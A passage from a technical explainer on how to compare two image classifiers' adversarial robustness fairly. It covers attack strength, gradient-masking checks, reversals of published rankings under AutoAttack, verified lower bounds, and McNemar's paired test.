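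A researcher can often find a stronger attack by studying how a particular network works and designing the attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues did this for 13 published defences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them, even though nearly all the original papers had already included attacks adapted to the defence. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and they conclude that nobody can automate the process. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component weakens the attack that generates the training images, the network doesn't learn to resist strong attacks.

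Adapting an attack to only one network can bias the comparison against that network, because the extra search brings only its measured accuracy closer to the true value. The fairest approach is to run every attack developed for either network on both, where it applies, and to count an image as broken for a network if any attack succeeds. A comparable effort should also go into finding the other network's weaknesses.

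### Checks for a pair

The checks below look for different reasons the main attack might miss adversarial examples. For all but the last, the warning sign is that the check finds adversarial examples for images where the main attack found none.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 during the attack | Vanishing gradients | Other causes |
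| Change the loss to DLR or the margin loss | Vanishing gradients, or a poor weighting of the wrong classes | A jagged loss surface |
| Target each wrong class | Pursuit of the wrong competitor | A jagged loss surface |
| Run a gradient-free attack | Misleading gradients of any kind | Mild masking, since these attacks are often weaker |
| Raise the budget to 255/255 | Severe masking, if any accuracy remains | Masking that a huge budget overcomes |

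At a budget of 255/255, the l-infinity ball contains every possible image, so an effective attack should reduce accuracy to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that an iterative attack using cross-entropy loss still left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at that budget, which showed that the attack was failing.

Another test is to replace a suspect component's gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Accuracy under attack was similar whether the attack used the real gradient or noise, so the real gradient gave the attack little useful information.

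A gradient-free attack can fail as well. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a new random positive number at every query. This never changes the predicted class, but it disrupts attacks that compare scores between queries. Anyone with white-box access can remove the random factor before testing.

Checks for gradient masking also need enough images. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026) fixed four checks in advance for a quantum attention model and variants that lacked one of its components. An attack with a huge budget had to succeed, a gradient-free attack had to do no better than PGD, the loss had to rise with the budget, and PGD had to beat random noise. All 50 evaluations passed, but each used only one preselected image, so any one evaluation could easily have missed masking that affected a tenth of the images.

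### Testing each network on its partner's images

Another check, which takes almost no extra computation, is to run each network on the altered images made for the other. Both sets of images lie within the same perturbation budget, so an image made for one network is a valid adversarial example for the other if the other misclassifies it. If network 1 classified some test images correctly under its own attack but misclassifies the versions made for network 2, the attack on network 1 was too weak.

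Suppose the two networks in the earlier example, with adversarial accuracies of 50% and 48%, were attacked on 10,000 test images. When each network is then tested on the images altered to attack the other, network 1 misclassifies 250 of the 5,000 images it had survived, and network 2 misclassifies only 20 of its 4,800. Counting these errors lowers the accuracies to 47.5% and 47.8%, which eliminates network 1's 2-point lead. The attack's slack was therefore at least 2.5 points on network 1 and 0.2 points on network 2. These are only lower bounds, since the true slack in this example is 4 points on network 1 and 1 point on network 2.

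The nearest published case is Croce and Hein's test of three related randomised classifiers, JEM-0, JEM-1 and JEM-10. They created adversarial images for JEM-0 and reused them on the other two. At 8/255, JEM-1's accuracy fell to 8.15% and JEM-10's to 9.92%, while the original paper's results implied about 42% and 48%. Images made for one network can therefore show that a closely related network's adversarial accuracy was seriously overestimated.

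If the exchange breaks no further images, that is weaker evidence, because adversarial images often fail to transfer between networks, especially when their architectures differ. The exchange can also miss a fault that both networks share. Lee and Chandrakasan attacked a network whose losses were near zero and tested the resulting images on related networks. Correcting the attack on the first network lowered the other networks' accuracy by 11.16 points on average, so the uncorrected images had been poor tests of those networks too.

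The exchange is stronger if the attack on network 2 continues after it first fools the network and saves the image with the highest loss. An attack that stops at its first success often produces an image that only just crosses network 2's decision boundary. Starting PGD on network 1 from the saved image may also find an error nearby, even if network 1 classifies the image itself correctly.

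## How often do small gaps survive a stronger attack?

When researchers attacked published networks again with stronger methods, pairs of networks less than a point apart in adversarial accuracy switched order in roughly half the cases. Most of those networks differed in several respects at once. A study of a training penalty called logit pairing gives cleaner evidence, because it compared networks trained with and without the penalty.

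### Logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. The penalty, which they recommended mainly as an addition to adversarial training, pushes the network to give an attacked image $x_i'$ nearly the same logits as the clean image $x_i$. For a batch of $m$ images, the training loss becomes

$$L_{\text{train}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(z(x_i), z(x_i')\big),$$

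where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss without the penalty, $d$ measures the distance between two lists of logits and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the penalty with full adversarial training, which uses only attacked images, and half adversarial training, which uses an equal mix of clean and attacked images. For each dataset, they kept the architecture and training length the same. They tested every network on 1,000 random test images with three untargeted PGD attacks of increasing strength. One image is therefore 0.1 points.

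| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 76.5/255 (0.3) | 16/255 |
| Default attack | 40 steps of 2.55/255, one run | 10 steps of 2/255, one run |
| Longer attack | 200 steps of 50/255, one run | 400 steps of 4/255, one run |
| Longer attack with restarts | 10,000 runs | 100 runs |

The default attacks can move a pixel value by only 1.33 times the budget on MNIST and 1.25 times on CIFAR-10, too little to get from one side of the l-infinity ball to the other. Mosbach and colleagues found the larger steps by searching over step sizes and step counts. The strongest MNIST attack uses 10,000 restarts and can require two million gradient computations for a single image.

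The table gives adversarial accuracy with and without logit pairing, and the gap in brackets.

| | Default attack | Longer attack | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full | 96.6% v 95.2% (+1.4) | 93.8% v 92.7% (+1.1) | 85.7% v 88.0% (−2.3) |
| MNIST, half | 97.2% v 95.6% (+1.6) | 95.3% v 93.1% (+2.2) | 89.9% v 88.2% (+1.7) |
| CIFAR-10, full | 19.0% v 16.0% (+3.0) | 8.1% v 7.6% (+0.5) | 6.4% v 6.7% (−0.3) |
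| CIFAR-10, half | 21.8% v 18.6% (+3.2) | 11.5% v 8.0% (+3.5) | 10.5% v 7.3% (+3.2) |

With full adversarial training on MNIST, logit pairing was still 1.1 points ahead after the longer attack. But that attack had lowered the two accuracies by 2.8 and 2.5 points, about twice the gap, a clear sign that the default attack had not converged. Restarts then lowered them by a further 8.1 and 4.7 points and put logit pairing behind.

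Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. In one run on the same MNIST pair, adversarial accuracy was 95.7% with logit pairing and 92.9% without. This lead was larger than under default PGD, so SPSA did not show that the lead was unreliable.

On CIFAR-10, the longer attack removed most of full adversarial training's lead before any restarts were added. The final deficit of 0.3 points is three images, so that pair is better described as a tie than as a win for the network without the penalty.

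Logit pairing kept its lead on both datasets when half of the training examples were adversarial. On CIFAR-10 the lead was 3.2 points under both the weakest and the strongest attack, although both networks' accuracy was 11.3 points lower under the strongest. Mosbach and colleagues were not sure that these leads reflected real robustness, since logit pairing might only make adversarial examples harder to find.

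A stronger attack can also widen a gap. Mosbach and colleagues used attacks that targeted a random wrong class on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With half adversarial training, logit pairing's lead grew from 1.2 points under the default attack to 4.1 under the strongest. With full adversarial training, the two networks were never more than 0.2 points apart.

Larger leads can also reverse under a stronger attack. Logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits and takes less compute than adversarial training, gave a CIFAR-10 network 27.0% accuracy under default PGD, compared with 16.0% for full adversarial training. Under the strongest attack, logit squeezing had 1.7% and adversarial training had 6.7%. The lead reversed because the penalty had distorted the loss surface that PGD climbs.

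### Close pairs among 25 published networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on 25 CIFAR-10 networks from published papers. For 24 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the paper had reported. For the other, a network by Qin and colleagues, it was 0.03 points higher. Qin and colleagues had tested their network with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

Sixteen pairs of these networks had reported accuracies within one point of each other. AutoAttack reversed the order of eight. The tables below name each network by the first author of its paper and list the network with the higher reported accuracy first. Where a paper supplied two networks, their clean accuracies distinguish them.

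| Pair | Reported gap | Gap under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wang (92.80% clean), Rice | +0.60 | −24.07 |
| Kim, Alayrac | +0.93 | −21.81 |
| Kumari, Qin | +0.23 | −3.72 |
| Engstrom, Qin | +0.48 | −3.59 |
| Ding, Mądry | +0.14 | −2.60 |
| Shafahi, Wong | +0.13 | −1.74 |
| Rice, Hendrycks | +0.60 | −1.50 |
| Ding, Shafahi | +0.99 | −0.03 |
| Engstrom, Kumari | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Mustafa, Pang (93.52% clean) | +0.92 | +0.28 |
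| Zhang, Mądry | +0.94 | +0.79 |
| Mądry, Wong | +0.98 | +0.83 |
| Mądry, Shafahi | +0.85 | +2.57 |
| Zhang, Ding | +0.80 | +3.39 |
| Rice, Kim | +0.77 | +19.20 |
| Hendrycks, Kim | +0.17 | +20.70 |

Ding's network had a reported accuracy of 47.18% and Mądry's 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, these fell to 41.44% and 44.04%, so Ding's network went from 0.14 points ahead to 2.60 points behind. Engstrom's network stayed ahead of Kumari's, as their accuracies fell from 53.29% and 53.04% to 49.25% and 49.12%, but the remaining gap of 13 images out of 10,000 is close to a tie.

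These reversals have two causes. A network can drop because its loss surface misleads gradient attacks, or because its original evaluation was less thorough than the other network's. The pairs with Qin's network look like the second case. Under the same attack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Qin's network was already about 4 points ahead of both Engstrom's and Kumari's.

Starting from the common attack removes that second cause. In Croce and Hein's results for untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, ten pairs of networks have accuracies within one percentage point of each other. AutoAttack reversed the order of four of those pairs.

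| Pair | Gap under Auto-PGD | Gap under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Qin | +0.94 | −18.62 |
| Pang (80.89% clean), Rice | +0.07 | −9.94 |
| Ding, Mao | +0.47 | −5.97 |
| Kumari, Engstrom | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Hendrycks, Rice | +0.23 | +1.50 |
| Zhang, Wong | +0.25 | +1.62 |
| Pang (80.89% clean), Kim | +0.43 | +9.26 |
| Hendrycks, Pang (80.89% clean) | +0.16 | +11.44 |
| Rice, Kim | +0.36 | +19.20 |
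| Hendrycks, Kim | +0.59 | +20.70 |

Engstrom's and Kumari's networks kept their order in the earlier table but count as a reversal here, because Kumari's led by 0.08 points under Auto-PGD and fell behind under AutoAttack. Ding's and Mądry's networks do not appear here because Auto-PGD put them 5.4 points apart, with Ding's ahead. AutoAttack reversed that order too, so even a gap of several points under the same attack did not guarantee that the order would hold.

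Neither 8 of 16 nor 4 of 10 is a reliable estimate of a general rate. Pairs that share a network are not independent. Six of the ten Auto-PGD pairs come from four networks, and Mądry's network appears in four of the 16 reported pairs. Some papers used only part of the test set, and Rice's accuracy appears as a round 58%, so the gaps in pairs that include Rice's network are approximate. The networks also differ in size, architecture and training data, so they are not strictly paired.

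Several of the networks masked their gradients, which produces reversals of 20 points or more. To see how much these networks affect the counts, we can leave out every network whose accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below its starting figure. That removes nine networks from the reported figures and seven from the Auto-PGD figures. The table also counts pairs whose starting accuracies differed by more than one point but no more than three.

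| Starting figures | Gap up to 1 point | Gap of 1 to 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, all networks | 8 of 16 reversed | 11 of 24 reversed |
| Reported, without large drops | 6 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Auto-PGD, all networks | 4 of 10 | 7 of 24 |
| Auto-PGD, without large drops | 2 of 4 | 1 of 15 |

Masking explains most reversals of gaps of one to three points. It does not explain the reversals of the smallest gaps, since about half of them remain after the exclusion. When both networks faced the same attack and networks with large drops were excluded, only one of 15 leads of one to three points disappeared, Wong's over Mądry's. Most leads held because AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of most remaining networks by similar amounts, with 16 of the 18 losing between 0.7 and 4.1 points relative to Auto-PGD. A lead of two points therefore usually held, but a lead of half a point often did not.

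That figure is encouraging, but it excludes networks whose accuracy falls by 10 points under a stronger attack. A researcher who has only run PGD can't tell whether to exclude either network without first running something like AutoAttack on both.

### Are reversals still found?

Small gaps may not survive a stronger attack, especially when one network in the pair is the other with an extra component. An early example is k-winners-take-all. The original paper claimed 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this component. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of each image, and concluded that the component made adversarial training worse.

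More recent cases appear on the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists AutoAttack accuracy next to the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found. As of April 2026, it included three networks with MeanSparse, a component that *MeanSparse* (2024) proposed adding to trained networks. The component replaces internal values close to their average with that average, which hides small changes from later layers. The leaderboard also lists the three original networks, so each comparison is closely matched. The last row shows a 2021 defence that added a neural ODE block, a layer defined by a differential equation, to an existing network.

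| Original network and added component | AutoAttack, without v with | Best known, without v with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 73.71% v 75.28% | 73.71% v 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 RaWideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 71.07% v 72.08% | 71.07% v 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 42.67% v 44.78% | 42.66% v 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-70-16, neural ODE block | 66.58% v 71.28% | 66.56% v 64.20% |

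In all four cases, the modified network led by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack but fell behind under a stronger attack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for the component when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, adding images made by attacking the original network was enough to reverse the lead.

*MeanSparse* included its own adaptive attack, which penalised changes to the values that the component would block. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this attack was stronger than 50-step PGD, but the improvement from MeanSparse remained. The later result on larger networks does not directly contradict that test, but it shows that an adaptive attack by a component's inventors can be too weak to establish a one-point gain.

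According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack automatically flags an evaluation as potentially unreliable when Square Attack, its gradient-free part, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based parts. The leaderboard flags the neural ODE network but none of the three MeanSparse networks. For example, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table shows a 2.1-point gain from MeanSparse under AutoAttack with no flag, and the problem appears only in the added evaluation.

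Ordinary adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. Eleven of them on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have a best-known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy, by 0.01 to 0.13 points. These differences reversed the order of only one pair of neighbouring entries. A network with 62.80% under AutoAttack, one image ahead of another with 62.79%, fell to 62.76%. The extra evaluations by Xie and colleagues also suggest that accuracy is stable, apart from the one network that lost almost a full point. However, the two accuracies are identical for most leaderboard entries, and many of those networks may never have been tested with anything stronger than AutoAttack.

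This stability applies to leads measured under AutoAttack. Comparisons that use only PGD can still be misleading, even for standard training methods. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces a network whose PGD accuracy is far above its AutoAttack accuracy. Small batches, a high learning rate, a low weight on the robustness term and more classes all made this more likely. If two TRADES networks differ only in batch size, PGD may therefore favour the one trained with smaller batches even if it is no more robust.

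Fast adversarial training, which uses a single gradient step to perturb each training image, can leave a similar difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with one such method had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255 and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network that lost only 3 points between the two attacks would be ahead under AutoAttack even if it had trailed by 5 points under PGD.

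Rankings change more among networks that were not adversarially trained. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked a large collection of mostly ordinary classifiers, first with an FGSM and PGD protocol and then with AutoAttack, and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two. The average robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04, so most of the networks scored near zero under AutoAttack and the differences between them were not very informative.

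Shortening AutoAttack brings back some of the uncertainty. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points above the RobustBench figures. The paper argues that comparisons are unaffected because every network was tested with the same settings. That would follow if the excess were the same for each network, but 0.5 is only an approximate overall figure. A shortened attack is enough to find large differences, but the full one is worth the extra computing time when two networks' accuracies are within a point of each other.

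## When can one network be proved more robust than the other?

Attacks alone can't prove that one network is more robust than another, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a test image and a budget, and tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify the image. The share of test images for which it succeeds is the network's verified accuracy $V$, which many papers call certified accuracy. Together with any attack $A$, it confines worst-case accuracy to an interval:

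$$V \le W \le R_A.$$

### How a verifier works

For each wrong class, the verifier computes a lower bound on the true class's score minus that class's score, valid everywhere in the ball. If all these bounds are positive, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values that each unit can take. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer multiplies by a matrix $M$ and adds $b$, its outputs have

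$$\mu' = M\mu + b, \qquad r' = |M|\,r,$$

where $|M|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $M$. This costs about as much as running the network twice. The ranges are often too wide, because IBP ignores the fact that units depend on the same pixels.

Suppose one pixel value may change by $d$, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is

$$m(d) = 0.15 - \text{ReLU}(d) - \text{ReLU}(-d).$$

Each ReLU term can reach 0.1, so IBP subtracts both maxima and gets a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin, which is too low to prove the image robust. But the two terms can't both be large at once, so the true minimum is 0.05 and the image is robust.

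Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. When the input $z$ to a ReLU unit can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines:

$$a z \le \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

In the example, the upper lines are $0.5d + 0.05$ and $-0.5d + 0.05$. They sum to 0.1 for every $d$, which gives an exact bound of 0.05 on the margin. In a deep network, the lines leave some slack at every layer, and this slack accumulates.

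Exact methods remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If $d$ is positive, the second ReLU term is zero, and if $d$ is negative, the first term is zero, so even IBP gives 0.05 in each case. Branch-and-bound verifiers keep splitting this way until they prove every case or find an adversarial example. With $n$ units whose sign is uncertain, there can be $2^n$ cases, so verifiers often run out of time before deciding an image.

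Verification can be slow, and its bounds can be loose. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that CROWN, a linear relaxation method, takes $Ln$ times as long as running the network, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of units in each. The paper also reports that, for one four-layer MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, three relaxed methods gave verified accuracies of 89.32% (IBP), 34.74% (CROWN) and 2.23% (an older linear relaxation). CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but this network had been trained to make its IBP bounds good. A low verified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier doesn't suit it. Since every successful proof is valid, a researcher can run several verifiers and count an image as verified if any of them succeeds.

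### The rule for a pair

Network 1 is provably more robust than network 2 on the test set if

$$V_1 > R_2,$$

where $R_2$ is network 2's accuracy under any attack at the same budget. The difference in worst-case accuracy is then at least $V_1 - R_2$. If neither network's verified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack, the intervals overlap and the order remains undecided.

Only the leading network, network 1, needs a verifier. An attack is enough for the other, so an ordinary network can be proved less robust than a verified one. The condition is still demanding, because the number of images on which the attack fails against network 1 but the verifier can't prove robustness must be smaller than the measured gap. With a 2-point gap on 10,000 images, the verifier may leave at most 199 such images unproved.

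### A proved lead on MNIST

Croce and Hein list an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which trains on a mixture of interval and linear bounds. They give a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its worst-case accuracy, and AutoAttack left 93.96%. A network trained with TRADES had 92.83% under AutoAttack. The CROWN-IBP network's worst-case accuracy is therefore higher by at least

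$$93.32 - 92.83 = 0.49 \text{ points},$$

or 49 of the 10,000 test images.

This holds only if both figures refer to the same images and the same budget. Croce and Hein attacked both networks at 0.3 on the whole MNIST test set. They don't repeat the budget beside the verified figure of 93.32%, but it fits a budget of 0.3. For networks trained with the method, Zhang and colleagues report best verified accuracies of about 96% at 0.2, 93% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' best figure at 0.3 is 92.98%, which would still exceed 92.83%.

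The two networks are not a matched pair, and the proof covers only these finished networks on these images. (Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that certified robustness can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random seed.)

### Pairs that differ only in training method

Zhang and colleagues also trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and the same weight on clean images, one with IBP and the other with CROWN-IBP. The table shows each network's interval, which runs from its verified accuracy to its accuracy under 200-step PGD, both calculated from the reported errors. The budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

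| Dataset and weight on clean loss | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Proved lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zero | 90.24–91.58% | 92.35–93.10% | 0.77 |
| MNIST, falling from 1 to 0.5 | 91.53–93.22% | 92.98–93.95% | none |
| MNIST, falling from 1 to 0 | 91.27–92.63% | 92.97–93.88% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, zero | 28.78–31.04% | 33.06–34.58% | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10, falling from 1 to 0.5 | 27.32–31.86% | 30.45–34.26% | none |
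| CIFAR-10, falling from 1 to 0 | 29.19–31.27% | 32.24–34.29% | 0.97 |

The CROWN-IBP network is provably more robust in four of the six pairs, so even a lead of well under a percentage point can be proved when the networks are easy to verify. A stronger attack on the IBP network might prove the same for the other two pairs. In the undecided MNIST pair, it would be enough to find adversarial examples for 25 more images.

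Comparing only verified accuracies would be a mistake because they are lower bounds on robust accuracy, just as accuracies under one attack are only upper bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for three pairs of convolutional networks, each pair consisting of a standard and a widened version of one architecture. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. If we assume that every image it neither verified nor timed out on is misclassified or has an adversarial example, adding the percentage of images that timed out to a network's verified accuracy gives the upper end of the interval for its robust accuracy.

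| Dataset and budget | Standard width | Widened |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81–30.17% | 28.35–32.36% |

Neither network has been proved more robust in any of the three pairs. At 2/255, the standard network's verified accuracy is 5.8 points higher, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images for the widened network, so the widened network could still be more robust. At 8/255, the standard network is close to being proved more robust. The verifier left 266 cases open across the two networks, and resolving 44 of them in the standard network's favour would complete the proof.

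### Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks

Most published comparisons on CIFAR-10 have no useful lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Two of the networks that Croce and Hein attacked at 8/255, Rice's and Qin's, have 53.42% and 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack. To prove Rice's network more robust, a verifier would have to certify it on more than 52.84% of the test images. But networks trained on PGD-altered images have no verified guarantee, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so we know only that each network's worst-case accuracy lies between zero and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

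Even networks trained specifically for verification fall far short of that figure. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a verified accuracy of 35.52% at 8/255 for its own method, the highest in its comparison apart from a network with a specialised architecture. Its clean accuracy was 55.13%, compared with 85.34% for Rice's network. Networks that can be proved robust usually make many more errors on unmodified images.

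A proof is still possible when the other network's accuracy under attack is below the first network's verified accuracy. The standard-width network in the table above has a verified accuracy of 35.49% at 8/255. Kim's network, one of those whose gradients misdirected earlier attacks, has an accuracy of only 34.22% under AutoAttack. The standard-width network is therefore provably more robust at 8/255, by at least 1.27 points, although its clean accuracy is 34 points lower.

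### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included two CIFAR-100 networks, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The larger one was almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. The competition also included vision transformers with only two or three layers, tested at 1/255, and VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. VGG-16's size exaggerates what can be proved, because some of its tests allowed only one pixel to change.

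Solving selected images is also much easier than verifying a whole test set. The transformer benchmark's organisers removed images that were easy to verify or that PGD could break, and kept 100 for each network. The full evaluation of the six convolutional networks above covered 60,000 cases, and the 2,994 that timed out took about 830 hours on their own, at 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 cases, the most of any tool, and had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results. Some errors come from rounding, since a proof may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in floating point. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at this problem on which 3% of the verifiers' results were wrong. If a proved lead is only a few images, the results on those images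 are worth checking with a second verifier.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both verified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its networks, which makes the interval rule easy to apply.

### How close do attacks come to the exact answer?

When verification takes too much computation, the next best evidence is how well attacks do on networks small enough for an exact solver. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) trained three small architectures (about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters) on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with changes that make verification easier. On roughly 2,250 test images per dataset, an exact solver searched for each image's $\ell_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary.

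One experiment compared the exact size of the smallest change that fools a network with the smallest successful change found by any of seven attacks, including PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and random noise. At their strongest settings, the attacks overestimated the exact distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. At faster settings, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%. A straight line relating the attacks' distances to the exact ones had an average $R^2$ of at least 0.99 in every case, where 1 is a perfect fit. The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, while the faster attacks alone ran in about eight hours on a desktop computer.

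These percentages are errors in distance, so they don't translate directly into points of accuracy. If the attacks overestimate every distance by a fraction $c$, the measured accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$R(\epsilon) = W\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1+c}\right).$$

With $c = 0.04$, a test at 8/255 measures worst-case accuracy at about 7.7/255. If the overestimate is equal for both networks, the test therefore ranks them correctly unless their robustness curves cross between 7.7/255 and 8/255. This is good support for comparing such networks by attack.

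A high $R^2$ means that the error is predictable across images within one network, but two networks can each have a nearly perfect fit with different slopes, so their overestimates can still differ. On CIFAR-10 at the strongest settings, the average overestimate had a standard deviation of 1.16 percentage points. If one network has an overestimate of 3.4% and another 1.0%, about one standard deviation either side of the mean, attacks at a nominal 8/255 test them at effective budgets 0.18/255 apart. For networks that lose 6 points of accuracy per 1/255, as one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did, this difference produces a spurious accuracy gap of about 1.1 points.

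The result is weaker evidence for larger networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest network in the experiment. Marro and Lombardi also excluded the images the solver could not finish, on average 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worse on those. The accuracy comes from seven attacks combined, so it is little evidence of how PGD performs on its own. None of the training methods was designed to mislead gradients, and Marro and Lombardi caution that the findings may not hold for other data or defences.

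Verified networks of intermediate size provide a further check on an attack's slack, which can't exceed $R_A - V$, the network's accuracy under the attack minus its verified accuracy. For the CROWN-IBP network on MNIST, AutoAttack's slack is at most 0.64 points. But that network was trained to have tight bounds, which probably also makes it easier to attack accurately.

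## How much of the gap could be chance in the choice of test images?

The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 are a sample from a much larger supply of similar photographs. A different 10,000 would have given a somewhat different gap, even with the same two networks and attack. Most claims about robustness are meant to cover images beyond those tested. If a claim covers only the tested images, there is no sampling error to estimate, as Kotawala points out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which calculates how many test questions are needed to tell two language models apart.

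### The four outcomes for a pair

Each image survives the attack on both networks, on neither, only on network 1, or only on network 2. An image that a network misclassifies before the attack counts as a failure for that network. Let $b$ be the number of images that survive only on network 1 and $c$ the number that survive only on network 2. These $b + c$ images are called discordant. Here is an example with $n$ = 10,000 images, of which 10% are discordant.

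| | Survives on network 2 | Fails on network 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives on network 1 | 4,450 | $b$ = 550 | 5,000 |
| Fails on network 1 | $c$ = 450 | 4,550 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,900 | 5,100 | 10,000 |

The adversarial accuracies are 50% and 49%. The 4,450 images that survive on both networks cancel in the subtraction, so the gap depends only on the discordant images:

$$R_1 - R_2 = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{550-450}{10{,}000} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

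To find its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation from one sample of images to another), score each image +1 if it survives only on network 1, −1 if only on network 2, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the gap, and the mean squared score is $(b+c)/n$. The variance of the scores is the second minus the square of the first. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives

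$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

In the example, the standard error is $\sqrt{999}/10{,}000$, or 0.32 points. The gap is therefore about 3.2 standard errors from zero, a ratio statisticians call $z$.

The two networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the variance of the difference between their accuracies. In the example, the correlation between their outcomes is 0.8, and leaving it out makes that variance five times too large. A common mistake is to use an unpaired test, which treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images. Each then has a standard error of 0.5 points, their difference has one of 0.71, and $z$ is only about 1.4. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, rejects the unpaired test for paired data as both invalid and less powerful. Across 40 comparisons of language models,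 Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically gave a required number of questions about twice that of the paired one.

With 1,000 images in the same proportions, $b$ is 55 and $c$ is 45. The gap is still 1 point, but its standard error is also 1 point, so $z$ is 1.0 and chance could easily have produced the gap.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such a table in 1947. Suppose the two networks are equally accurate under the attack across all images of this kind. Each discordant image is then as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With $b+c$ tosses, the difference $b-c$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $b+c$, which gives the statistic

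$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The p-value is the probability that two equally accurate networks would produce a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. A $\chi^2$ above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05, which is significant at the 5% level. The larger example has $\chi^2 = 10.0$ and a p-value of 0.0016, and the smaller has $\chi^2 = 1.0$ and a p-value of 0.32.

The chi-squared form relies on a normal approximation. The exact form adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead:

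$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}},$$

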